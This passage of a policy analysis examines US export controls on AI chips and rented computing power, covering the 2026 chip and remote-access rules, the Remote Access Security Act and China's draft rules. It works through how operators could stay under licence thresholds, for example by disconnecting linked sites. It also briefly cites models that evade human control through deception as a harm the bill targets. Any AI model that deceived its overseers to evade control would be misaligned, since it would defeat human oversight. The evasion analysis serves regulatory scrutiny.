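The thresholds in the January 2026 chip rule determine how officials review a licence application. BIS had previously applied a "presumption of denial" to advanced chips for China, meaning that officials refused an application unless the applicant gave them a strong reason not to. The new rule, in the Federal Register (2026), replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Exporters still need a licence for chips below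 both thresholds, but they have a realistic chance of getting one.

BIS named two chips that qualify. Nvidia's H200, essentially an H100 with faster memory, has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. The TPP ceiling is less than 1% above the MI325X, so BIS probably set it to fit products already on the market. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, is well above the ceiling. Both qualifying chips have more than three times the TPP at which paragraph 3A090.a begins, but the rule contains no estimate of what a Chinese buyer could do with chips this fast.

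The other conditions affect who gets the chips more than the ceilings do. Before each shipment, an independent laboratory located and headquartered in the United States must test the chips, or a sample that it chooses, and confirm that they are no more powerful than the application states. The laboratory must have no financial interest in the sale apart from its fee. A laboratory is well suited to this job because a chip's speed and memory do not depend on who buys it.

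The exporter must also explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch. Sales of a chip to China, measured in computing power, may not exceed half of its sales to American users, so a chip designed only for China would have a limit of zero. This rules out selling chips designed only for China, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H800, at least for companies that want case-by-case review.

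Several conditions concern the recipient and its own customers:

- The recipient must describe its physical security and its know-your-customer (KYC) procedures, the checks by which it establishes who its customers are.
- Military users, weapons programmes and companies on BIS's list of restricted parties may not use the chips, in person or remotely.
- The exporter must give BIS a list of intended infrastructure customers that are located in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.
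- A recipient that rents out the chips may not pass on the parameters of models trained on them to anyone whom the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.

BIS can thus regulate a cloud business without treating cloud computing as an export, because the recipient accepts the conditions in return for the chips. But the list of remote users has no minimum usage level. A Chinese cloud provider would apparently have to name a student who rents one GPU for an afternoon, and the list would be out of date within days. A volume threshold would make the list shorter and more useful.

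BIS can do little to enforce the rule after the chips are delivered. It promises to check the certifications routinely, but it would have to do so in China, and a restricted user could get access through a customer that looks legitimate. The ban on passing on a trained model is especially hard to enforce because the model fits on a few storage drives. BIS's most practical penalty is to refuse the recipient's next application, which matters only while the recipient wants more American chips.

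The rule also limits case-by-case review to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The presumption of denial remains for re-exports from other countries and for Chinese companies' facilities outside China. A Shanghai company could therefore get case-by-case review for H200s it would use in China, but would probably be refused the same chips for its own data centre in Malaysia. This is odd, because American officials might find the chips easier to inspect in Malaysia. The need for testing in the United States may explain the treatment of re-exports, but it does not explain the treatment of Chinese companies' facilities abroad.

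BIS expected only about 100 more licence applications a year, few enough for officials to examine individually. Case-by-case review would be much harder if every company that rents a cluster had to go through it.

### Direct power over remote access

The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that the Export Control Reform Act lets the government control. Neither version of the bill sets a numerical threshold, so BIS would still have to write a rule and choose one. The versions in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) differ in how much freedom they give BIS.

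| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to US jurisdiction under the act | Only items on BIS's control list |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Iran, North Korea and Russia |
| Means of access | Any network connection | Infrastructure as a service, as NIST defines it |
| Required finding by the Secretary of Commerce | Use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy | Use of the item "has demonstrated a serious risk" through software |
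| Duration | No expiry date | Ten years |

The House version applied to any foreign person, so it could in principle cover a French bank's use of ordinary rented servers if the Secretary found a serious risk in it. Some members seem to have had a narrower bill in mind. During the debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner described its targets as "foreign persons of concern" from four countries and gave examples involving surveillance, weapons of mass destruction and cyber-attacks. His description fits the Senate version well.

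The required finding is the main legal safeguard in both versions. "Could pose" is a weak test, because almost any powerful computer could pose a serious risk in the wrong hands. "Has demonstrated" might be too strong. The Senate text gives examples such as training a model that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build, or one that evades human control through deception. The text supports two readings. If the Secretary must show that a particular customer has already done something like this, the licence requirement comes too late. If evidence about the same type of chip is enough, a dangerous model trained by anyone, including an American laboratory, might satisfy the test. Congress could avoid this problem by requiring evidence that a use is *likely* to contribute significantly to a named harm.

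Representative Bill Huizenga summed up the supporters' case for the bill when he told the House that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". In *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025), the Senate sponsors gave an example much like the Shanghai order: a Chinese firm rents a cluster of controlled chips in an overseas data centre, and the Commerce Department can require a licence.

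The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, supports the bill but considers the Senate version too narrow. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* points out that a company could train the same model on the same chips through a managed platform, without renting infrastructure as NIST defines it. IAPS would therefore extend the bill to platform services, including any managed service that lets a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model.

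This criticism is convincing. Under the Senate text, a provider could escape a licence requirement by adding management software to the machines it already rents out. But the word "operate" in the IAPS proposal may cover more than intended, since a customer of a hosted model could be said to operate it. Limiting the addition to training and to models that the customer supplies would prevent the evasion without restricting ordinary hosted models.

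IAPS also cites an estimate that Chinese companies may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would increase China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60% in 2026. IAPS bases this on outside reports and presents it conditionally. If the estimate is even roughly right, these rentals amount to more than thirteen times a national limit under the AI Diffusion Rule.

The House version would also cover software services, and so probably access to hosted American models. In a case IAPS describes, the Secretary of Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere in the world. The letter relied on controls meant for military intelligence and defined an export as sending or taking the model out of the United States. It left unclear whether letting a foreigner use the model over the internet counted as an export,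 but Anthropic shut off access to the models anyway. IAPS concludes that Congress could use the bill to say what BIS may and may not do about hosted models, so that officials need not stretch other powers. A separate provision would be better still, because hosted models need a test based on what they can do.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. The House version went to the Senate in January. PolicySoup's legislative tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*, showed the Senate version in the Banking Committee in June. That month the bill's House sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, proposed adding it to the annual defence bill, according to the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Congress passes a defence bill nearly every year, so members often attach other measures to it.

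Three other chip bills have done better by this route. The Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) named the AI Overwatch, MATCH and Chip Security Acts in July. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House defence bill included all three. Neither mentions the Remote Access Security Act.

Even if it passes, the act will cover only items under US jurisdiction. A Malaysian data centre full of Huawei chips could rent them to anyone, unless those chips depend on American technology in a way that brings them under US rules.

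### Control by the country of origin

The American measures try to keep computing power from Chinese companies, while China's draft rules of 16 October 2026 are meant to control what those companies take abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reported that the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and computing clusters. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

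The draft would require a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to offer access to it through a website, an app or a programming interface (which lets one program send requests to another). A Chinese company could therefore serve customers in Brazil from a data centre in China without a licence, but would need one to install the same model on servers in São Paulo. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

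This distinction resembles the one BIS made in 2014, when it held that using a program on the seller's server is not an export of the software. The distinction makes sense if the government mainly fears losing control of the model, because a user who sees only answers cannot copy the parameters directly. It does little to prevent misuse, because someone who wants help with a cyber-attack can get the answers they need wherever the server is.

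The draft could also reinforce American policy by accident. A Chinese laboratory that wants to run a restricted model on rented chips in Malaysia might need Beijing's permission to deploy the model, while the company renting out the chips needs Washington's permission to buy them. Running the model in China would avoid the Chinese requirement, but it would use chips that are scarce there. Companies already have to consider this because, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026), exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

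Europe's general export rules have no equivalent restriction on rented processing power. Under the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, exporting includes sending software or technology abroad electronically and making it available electronically to people outside the EU. Great Britain kept almost the same definition from an earlier EU regulation. "Making available" probably covers a foreign customer who can download a controlled design from a European server. Renting out processors appears to fall outside both definitions, for much the same reason that BIS gave in 2009. Both legal systems also control some technical assistance to weapons programmes, and those controls could apply to a provider that knowingly helps with such work.

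### Choosing among the forms

A restriction should apply to whatever makes the transaction dangerous. If a government fears theft of chips or models from poorly guarded buildings, location and security matter most, so a country limit or a security condition is reasonable. If it fears that a particular laboratory will train a dangerous model, the restriction should apply to that laboratory wherever it operates. The AI Diffusion Rule addressed both risks largely by location, so Poland had the same limit as countries where smuggling was much more likely.

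The duty should also fall on someone who has the necessary information. A chipmaker knows how fast its chips are and where it shipped them, but it has to ask the operator about tenants. The operator knows how much each tenant rents, but often only the tenant knows what it is training. The January 2026 rule makes the exporter vouch for its customer's customers. The exporter can pass on a list of them, but it can't do much to ensure that the list is right.

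A government has the most influence over a buyer before the chips arrive. It can use that influence by attaching conditions to the sale, but it cannot easily add them once the chips are installed. A direct power to restrict remote access would cover installed chips, but the government might then have to enforce it against a foreign operator that needs nothing more from American suppliers, with help from a local government that may not share its aims.

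Mistakes are easier to correct in a rental than in a sale, because an operator can close an account but BIS could not recall 2,000 chips from Shanghai. This supports a higher threshold for rentals than for sales of the same chips, as long as officials review each rental while it is running. The argument is weaker for harms that need little computing, since a customer could finish training a small biological model before any review was likely to begin.

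It also matters how long a restriction lasts, because data centres take years to plan and pay for. BIS wrote the AI Diffusion Rule under existing powers, and the next administration abandoned it within four months. A statute takes longer to pass and is harder to undo, even if it contains a bad definition. It is safest for Congress to define the activity and the harm, and for BIS to choose what to measure and where to set the threshold.

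For the Shanghai order, these criteria favour requiring a licence for the rental itself, holding the operator responsible, and applying the threshold to each customer's total. BIS does not clearly have the power to require such a licence without a new statute, but it can restrict the chips that the operator has yet to buy.

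## Counting rented computing power: the US rule of November 2026

BIS's remote-access rule applies its licence requirement to the chips a data centre buys, but its threshold is based on the computing power the data centre rents out. BIS had not set a numerical threshold for rented capacity before. The term "Super Intelligence" (SI) in the rule means AI, which an executive order renamed, so "SI semiconductors" are ordinary AI chips.

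### When a supplier needs a licence

Under the new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, anyone who exports or re-exports an advanced chip, or transfers it within a foreign country, needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chip will go to a data centre supplying more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers AI chips under entry 3A090, computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

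The data centre can be in any country. *Remote Access Security Act*, a page by the data-centre services company Introl, describes two earlier rentals of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Chinese company INF Tech rented 2,300 through a data centre in Indonesia, and Tencent signed contracts worth $1.2 billion for 15,000 through the Japanese provider Datasection. If each chip had the TPP of a B200, about 36,000, the rentals totalled roughly 83 million and 540 million TPP. Suppliers would now need a licence to send chips to either project, even though Japan is a close ally.

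"Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also requires exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including their direct and indirect ownership. But the test applies at the time of the transaction. An exporter that had good reason to believe a Malaysian operator would serve only local banks has not broken the rule if the operator later takes on a customer in Shanghai.

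Foreign manufacturers often rely on an exception to US export rules, which normally do not apply to a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up a small enough share of its value. Morrison Foerster explain that companies cannot use this exception if they know the chips are going to a covered use, even after the chips are built into a foreign server.

### Whose computing power counts

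A customer is covered if it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is covered, but a Singapore company with Chinese founders and no Chinese parent is not, unless its real headquarters is in China. Read literally, the test also covers an American carmaker's subsidiary headquartered in Shanghai. China is the main target, but Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* listed 22 countries in D:5 in early 2025, including Iraq, Lebanon and Nicaragua.

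The rule covers indirect as well as direct access. If a Chinese laboratory rents 1,000 chips from a reseller in Dubai, which rents them from an operator in Malaysia, the operator is still serving a covered company, even if it knows only the reseller's name.

It is less clear whether the 12 million TPP applies to each covered customer or to all of them together. BIS's summary of the rule refers to significant volumes of computing for "companies", while its background section refers to a significant volume for "an entity". Among law firms, Morrison Foerster describes computing power supplied to "companies", while Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to "an entity".

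The threshold is probably better read as a combined total for all covered customers. It describes what a data centre provides, and Morrison Foerster advise operators to consider separating the computing that serves covered customers from the computing that serves everyone else. That advice would make most sense if BIS counts all covered customers together. Counting each legal entity separately would also let a large company stay under the threshold by dividing its order among subsidiaries. The parent test would make each subsidiary a covered customer, but would not by itself add their orders together. The word "aggregate" before "TPP" is ambiguous, since it could just mean adding up chips. Counting all covered customers together is the safer choice for an operator.

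Morrison Foerster reports that the rule also combines "linked data centers" into one total. These are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. Combining them closes the gap that clusters created in the old computer controls.

The definition is much stricter for a large cloud company than for a small operator. Large providers commonly connect their data centres to move work between them and keep copies of customers' data. If BIS treated such a worldwide network as linked, a provider with a few hundred chips for Chinese customers in each of several countries could exceed the threshold. An operator with the same number of chips in unconnected buildings would stay below it.

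### Changes of use and existing customers

The EAR treat a change in an item's use as an in-country transfer, even if the item does not move. BIS uses this definition to extend the control to chips that operators already own. For example, if a Malaysian operator bought 2,000 H100s for a local bank and the bank leaves, the operator needs a licence before renting 1,000 of them to a Shanghai laboratory. It needs the licence even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

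This comes close to licensing the rental itself, which BIS has long said it does not do. Legally, the licence is for a new use of the hardware, but in practice the operator must still ask the US government before accepting a customer.

A transfer is harder to identify when an operator was already serving the customer before 19 November 2026, because nothing moves or changes. BIS gave these operators 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The wording suggests that the main penalty is losing access to new chips. That is a serious threat to an operator that is still expanding, but a weaker one to one whose building is full and whose chips will earn money for several more years.

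The rule also treats customers differently depending on whether their service began by the publication date. An operator that began serving a large Chinese customer on 18 November has 90 days to get a licence, but one that starts on 20 November with chips it already owns needs a licence before it begins. Chinese companies therefore had a reason to reserve capacity early, and Reuters reported that they were doing so. A reservation might not help a customer that had not started using the machines by 19 November, because the provision refers to data centres already "providing" computing power.

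Hardware in transit has a shorter grace period. Qualifying shipments already on their way when the rule took effect can arrive without the new licence until 21 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, reasoning that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is difficult to apply because it depends on what the customer is running, while the threshold depends only on hardware.

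A social media company can use the same GPUs to recommend videos in the evening and train a language model overnight. If it rents 1,500 H100s and uses half of them for recommendations, the operator has to know whether to count 1,500 chips, 750 or none. This matters because 750 is just under the threshold. Modern recommender systems also use some of the same methods as language models, so even an engineer with access to the software might struggle to classify a training run.

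The Singapore operator DayOne earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer, which Reuters believed was ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026), an article for the Korean site iNews24, adds that DayOne had just secured about $3.67 billion of further financing to expand in Malaysia. ByteDance runs a well-known recommender system, but according to a Financial Times report cited in the article, it also trains AI models in South-East Asia. How much of DayOne's business needs a licence could therefore depend on how ByteDance divides its chips between recommending content and training models.

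### The five countries and other provisions

The separate licence requirement for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of the 12 million TPP threshold. A Malaysian university that orders eight H100s for its own researchers is far below the threshold, but its supplier still needs a licence because of the destination.

The exemption for companies based in the United States requires monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). It does not exempt them from the remote-access control. An American cloud company could use the exemption to import chips for its Singapore data centre, but would need a licence to use them for Chinese customers above the threshold.

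The plan changed shortly before publication. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that the requirement would apply to seven countries, including Norway and South Africa, and that American-run data centres would be exempt only if they blocked remote access from China and certain other countries. The published rule applies to five countries, and the Secretary of Commerce can add more after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

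BIS also promised to monitor countries that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from them, add licence requirements for chips or lower their status under US export rules. These governments have a lot to lose. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* noted that Malaysia was on track to become the world's third-largest data centre country by 2026. Affected governments might respond by policing their operators more closely or by looking for suppliers outside American control.

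Two other provisions affect what Chinese companies can do without renting computing power. Foreign factories that make or package advanced chips must presume that many of these chips are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise. BIS removed some of the ways to rebut this presumption when the chip's designer, or the designer's parent company, is based in a country that faces a licence requirement. That makes it harder for a Chinese company to have an AI chip made through a design office in Malaysia.

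The rule also removed the entry that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for the parameters of advanced AI models, so a customer that trains a model abroad, whether under a licence or below the threshold, does not face that particular restriction when it downloads the model.

### What 12 million TPP can do in a year

The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 758 H100s, at 15,824 TPP each. The newer B200 has more than twice the TPP of an H100, so about 333 B200s reach the threshold. They would fit in 42 standard servers of eight chips each.

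The total for a year follows from the definition of TPP:

1. At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP is 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17.
2. Training rarely achieves the peak speed. At 40% of the peak, the chips perform 3 × 10^17 operations per second.
3. A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, which gives about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

At 8-bit precision, the same hardware can theoretically perform twice as many operations, although its TPP stays the same. The table shows how long a customer at the threshold would need to reach three amounts of training compute.

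| Training compute | Example | At 16-bit | At 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | DeepSeek's V3 | 4.2 months | 2.1 months |
| 10^25 FLOP | The EU's presumption of systemic risk | 12.7 months | 6.3 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | The usual threshold in American AI laws | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |

The 8-bit figures are probably optimistic. DeepSeek trained V3 largely at 8-bit precision and reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. The training therefore ran at about a third of the chips' 16-bit peak speed, or a sixth of their 8-bit peak. At the same efficiency, 758 chips would take about five months to train V3. Chips such as the B200 can also use 4-bit numbers, which would halve the 8-bit times if developers could train at that precision without losing efficiency or quality.

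Either way, a customer at the threshold cannot train a leading model soon enough to be useful, since a model that takes five years to train will be obsolete long before it is finished. BIS could have set a much higher threshold if it wanted only to stop Chinese companies from training leading models on rented chips. Training with 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 16-bit precision takes about 463 million TPP, or 29,000 H100s, almost 39 times the threshold.

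A low threshold does make evasion harder. A laboratory that wanted those 29,000 chips without a licence would have to spread them over at least 39 data centres. Connecting the data centres for training could also make them "linked", and their totals would then be counted together. A laboratory might try to use its own software to connect sites that belong to different operators, with training methods that need little communication between sites. BIS would then have to decide whether such sites are linked, and the operators might not know about one another.

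In its background section, BIS says the aim is to prevent the use of computing power for "training or running" advanced models. The low threshold suits running models better than training them, but linking matters much less for running. DeepSeek reported that over 24 hours in February 2025 it used an average of 1,814 H800s to serve the users of its V3 and R1 models. This is about 2.4 times the threshold, so three unconnected data centres, each just below the threshold and needing only a copy of the model, could have run the whole service.

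The threshold is therefore strict for training models but fairly easy to avoid when running them. It also covers work between the two, such as adapting an existing model or doing the many small experiments that precede a large training run. A Chinese laboratory that trains its largest models at home would still find 2,000 rented chips very useful for such work.

### Counting the same chips in different ways

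Suppose an operator has linked data centres in Johor and Singapore and a separate one in Bangkok. It rents out 2,800 H100s, all starting on the same day.

| Site | Tenant | H100s | Rental period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor | Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company | 400 | 3 months |
| Johor | Shenzhen company | 300 | 2 years |
| Johor | Thai bank | 1,200 | 2 years |
| Singapore | Dubai subsidiary of the same Beijing company | 400 | 3 months |
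| Bangkok | Singapore subsidiary of the same Beijing company | 500 | 3 months |

The bank is not a covered customer, so its chips do not count. For the others, the result depends on how the operator adds up their chips.

| Method | Largest total | TPP | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each tenant at each site | 500 chips, Bangkok | 7.9 million | No |
| All covered tenants at each site | 700 chips, Johor | 11.1 million | No |
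| Each tenant across linked sites | 500 chips, Bangkok | 7.9 million | No |
| Each corporate group across linked sites | 800 chips, Beijing company | 12.7 million | Yes |
| All covered tenants across linked sites | 1,100 chips, Johor and Singapore | 17.4 million | Yes |
| Each corporate group across all sites | 1,300 chips, Beijing company | 20.6 million | Yes |

If BIS counts all covered tenants across linked sites, the operator needs a licence for Johor and Singapore but not for Bangkok. It could avoid the requirement by disconnecting Johor from Singapore, which would leave totals of 700 and 400. That would make its service less reliable without reducing the Beijing company's capacity.

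Combining unrelated tenants also treats the Shenzhen company oddly. Its 300 chips would need no licence if it were the only covered tenant, but they help push the total over the threshold because the Beijing company rents from the same operator. The threshold then acts as a shared quota, and an operator may turn away a small Chinese customer because a larger one has used most of it. Counting each corporate group's chips across all the operator's sites would fit the rule's purpose better. This would combine the chips rented by the Beijing company's subsidiaries without adding the Shenzhen company's, although the operator would need reliable information on who owns each tenant.

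None of these methods accounts for how long the chips are rented. One H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak performs about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. At that rate, the Beijing company's 1,300 chips would perform about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP in three months, and the Shenzhen company's 300 chips would perform about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP in two years. The smaller tenant could therefore do almost twice as much computing, though more slowly. Cumulative use is a better guide to the total amount of training, but an operator that waits for it to build up may discover the problem after the customer has downloaded its model. The operator could instead multiply the number of chips by the length of the contract before the rental begins.

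Nvidia's 51% quota for its overseas cloud partners is based instead on the share of revenue from outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). If every tenant in the example pays the same price per chip, covered customers account for 57% of revenue in the first three months, so the operator fails the test. Over the first year they account for 34%, so it passes. A revenue limit is simple for a supplier to demand, but it lets an operator accept more Chinese customers as it grows. An operator with 100,000 chips could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese laboratories and still comply.

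### The government's case and the reactions

In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control on remote access "a logical extension" of the existing controls on shipping chips, since a Chinese company already needed a licence to have advanced chips delivered to its own subsidiary abroad.

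The argument is reasonable, because a laboratory can train much the same model on rented chips as on its own. But the control on renting chips is still much looser than the control on buying them. A Chinese company needs a licence to buy one H100 for a subsidiary in Malaysia, yet it can rent several hundred there without a licence if the operator already has the chips and the company's total stays below the threshold.

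Lawyers have objected most to what BIS implies about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions on this point "significant but contestable". The main ground for contesting them is BIS's own 2009 opinion on cloud computing. Wiley states in its alert that US export controls did not previously bar data centres from providing remote access to places where the hardware would need a licence.

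An earlier project might still have broken the rules in force at the time if the chips really belonged to a Chinese company's subsidiary, or if the operator knew that the customer was doing weapons work. But if BIS treated ordinary rentals as past violations, it would punish companies for relying on its published opinions. Even the possibility of this could make lenders and insurers nervous about data centres that operated lawfully.

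According to BIS's press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan. This does not make the rule wrong, and BIS is still responsible for enforcing it. But BIS's engineers and advisory committees worked out its earlier chip formulas. If they had little part in drafting this rule, companies' comments will matter more than usual for finding technical mistakes.

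Nvidia had opposed wider controls on overseas data centres, according to a report by The Information cited by iNews24. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that after the rule appeared, Nvidia warned customers that they could face legal action for serving Chinese clients. The Russian news site Lenta.ru's *Лишившийся гендиректора техногигант предупредил клиентов о связанных с Китаем рисках* (2026) attributes the story to CNBC's sources and adds that Nvidia also saw a risk to itself. This concern makes sense under a knowledge standard, because a chipmaker that learns about an operator's Chinese tenants may no longer be able to sell to that operator without a licence.

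US officials already suspected Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, of passing Nvidia chips to China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that it also sold remote access to Chinese companies. The two accusations are legally very different, because selling remote access was generally lawful before November.

The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, argues that the threshold is so low that it covers almost any AI data centre. She is right about their size, since 758 H100s and their servers use about one megawatt of electricity and new AI data centres often use a hundred times as much. But the threshold applies to the computing that covered customers receive, so a large data centre with no such customers needs no licence under this part of the rule. Her claim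 is most accurate in South-East Asia, where she finds that Chinese firms dominate the rental market.

### Early effects

Operators began looking for other customers within days. Stan (2026), in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*, reported on 25 November that the price of renting Nvidia's B300 chips had fallen. The head of Liquid Compute, a company in the rental market, said that Asian data centres were "trying to broker" their capacity into the United States. Prices would be expected to fall if Chinese customers were leaving, but six days is too short to separate the effect of the rule from other changes in the market. Customers elsewhere can also rent the same chips for less.

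SemiAnalysis puts the AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion, which suggests a larger shift. Tencent's reported contracts cost about $80,000 per chip. At that price, $12.58 billion would pay for about 157,000 Blackwell chips. If they were B200s, they would equal roughly 360,000 H100s, about half of the 670,000 that IAPS estimated Chinese companies might be renting. The comparison is rough because contracts differ in length and some of the delayed business may return once operators have licences.

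Some of the disruption comes from companies being more cautious than the rule requires. AIAIAI.FYI cites reports that Nvidia told partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. A complete halt affects local universities and banks as well as operators with Chinese tenants. Much of this caution may disappear if BIS approves licences quickly, but slow decisions could make case-by-case review close to a ban.

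### What is open until January 2027

The rule is an interim final rule, so it is already in force while BIS accepts comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. BIS can then revise the rule or leave it as it is. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up capacity as key subjects for comments.

Several points would benefit from a plain answer in the final version:

- whether the 12 million TPP is a limit for each corporate group or for all covered customers together;
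- whether sites that belong to different operators become linked when a customer connects them;
- whether two customers who use the same 500 chips at different times of day count as 500 chips or 1,000;
- whether operators can subtract chips that run recommender systems from a customer's total, and what evidence they need;
- whether capacity that a customer reserved before 19 November, but had not yet used, qualifies for the 90-day period.

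Companies can also argue that the threshold should be higher because 12 million TPP is far too little to train a leading model. Supporters of strict controls can reply that separate sites could still run such models for millions of users. BIS would have to decide whether the threshold is mainly meant to address the risks of training models or of running them. It would also have to decide how often to review the number, because each new generation of chips reaches 12 million TPP with fewer machines.

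Operators with existing Chinese customers face a deadline of 17 February, only 29 days after the comment period closes. Most will therefore have to count their customers' chips and apply for licences before they know whether BIS will change the method.

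## What providers and customers must disclose

To know whether it has crossed the 12 million TPP threshold, a data centre operator has to find out who ultimately owns each tenant and whether the tenant lets other companies use its chips. If a tenant claims the exemption for recommender systems, the operator also has to find out what the tenant is running. The operator's records show only how many chips each account has, for how long, and who pays, so it has to get the other information from someone else.

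### Who holds the information

Four parties each hold part of the information a regulator needs. The last two columns of the table are recommendations, not current law.

| Who holds it | What to disclose | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Legal name, ultimate owners, headquarters, purpose, location of users, subtenants | The provider | Before getting access, and whenever an answer changes |
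| Cloud provider | Chips assigned to each large customer at each site, length of rental, resale, refusals | The export control agency | Before a customer crosses the threshold, then every quarter |
| Chip seller | Type and number of chips, delivery site, later transfers it learns about | The export control agency | At delivery and after each transfer |
| Model developer | Planned training runs, dangerous capabilities, safeguards, serious incidents | A public body that can evaluate models | Before training and before release; within days for incidents |

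Customers should report to the provider first because the provider can refuse service and the government has no use for the names of most small customers. The January 2026 chip rule instead requires exporters to list certain remote customers of any size.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) mention a registry in which companies would report every sale and transfer of advanced AI chips. Officials would then have a count of each operator's chips without relying on the operator to supply it. A developer's duties should also not depend on its provider, because some developers own their data centres or have close financial ties to the company that does. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports.

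Most of the table covers identity and quantity, which can be checked against company registers and invoices. The information on dangerous capabilities and safeguards concerns risk and takes judgement to describe. Applying a threshold requires only identity and quantity. Officials need the risk information afterwards, when they decide what to do about a customer or model above the threshold.

### A know-your-customer scheme for computing power

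Banks have long had to identify their customers. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapted the banks' methods to companies that rent out computing power. Their scheme has five steps:

1. **Set a threshold.** The government and industry choose a total number of operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were leading models at the time.
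2. **Check customers above it.** The provider identifies the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it. It verifies the answers against official registers, asks what the computing is for and looks into any subtenants. It then watches for changes, keeps records of whom it accepted or refused, and reports customers that match a "high-risk" profile.
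3. **Build government capacity.** A new unit in the Commerce Department runs the scheme, fines providers that ignore it and can order them to stop serving a customer.
4. **Bring in other countries.** The United States persuades countries with many data centres to adopt matching rules.
5. **Review the scheme.** The government revises the threshold and the checks as technology and risks change.

A high-risk customer might be on a US sanctions list, have unclear funding, or ask for far more computing power than leading models normally need. The signs Egan and Heim list include internet addresses in a country of concern and managers affiliated with its research institutions, but these are weaker evidence because many ordinary companies would have them too. A provider that sees only weak signs like these should question the customer before reporting it.

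Under the scheme, the provider converts chip-hours, which it already records for billing, into operations. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold. The provider cuts off a customer that reaches the threshold without passing the checks. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and a customer runs 2,000 H100s at 40% of their 16-bit peak. The customer reaches the threshold after 146 days, so the 80% warning leaves 29 days for the checks. With 20,000 chips, the same warning leaves less than three days. For orders that large, the provider would have to check the customer before the contract starts, which is realistic because such customers usually negotiate with sales staff and reserve their chips in advance.

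BIS's threshold of 12 million TPP measures capacity, so an operator can cross it as soon as it assigns the chips. Warnings at the same percentages would come at about 379 and 607 H100s rented to covered customers, and the operator would have to base them on orders rather than past use.

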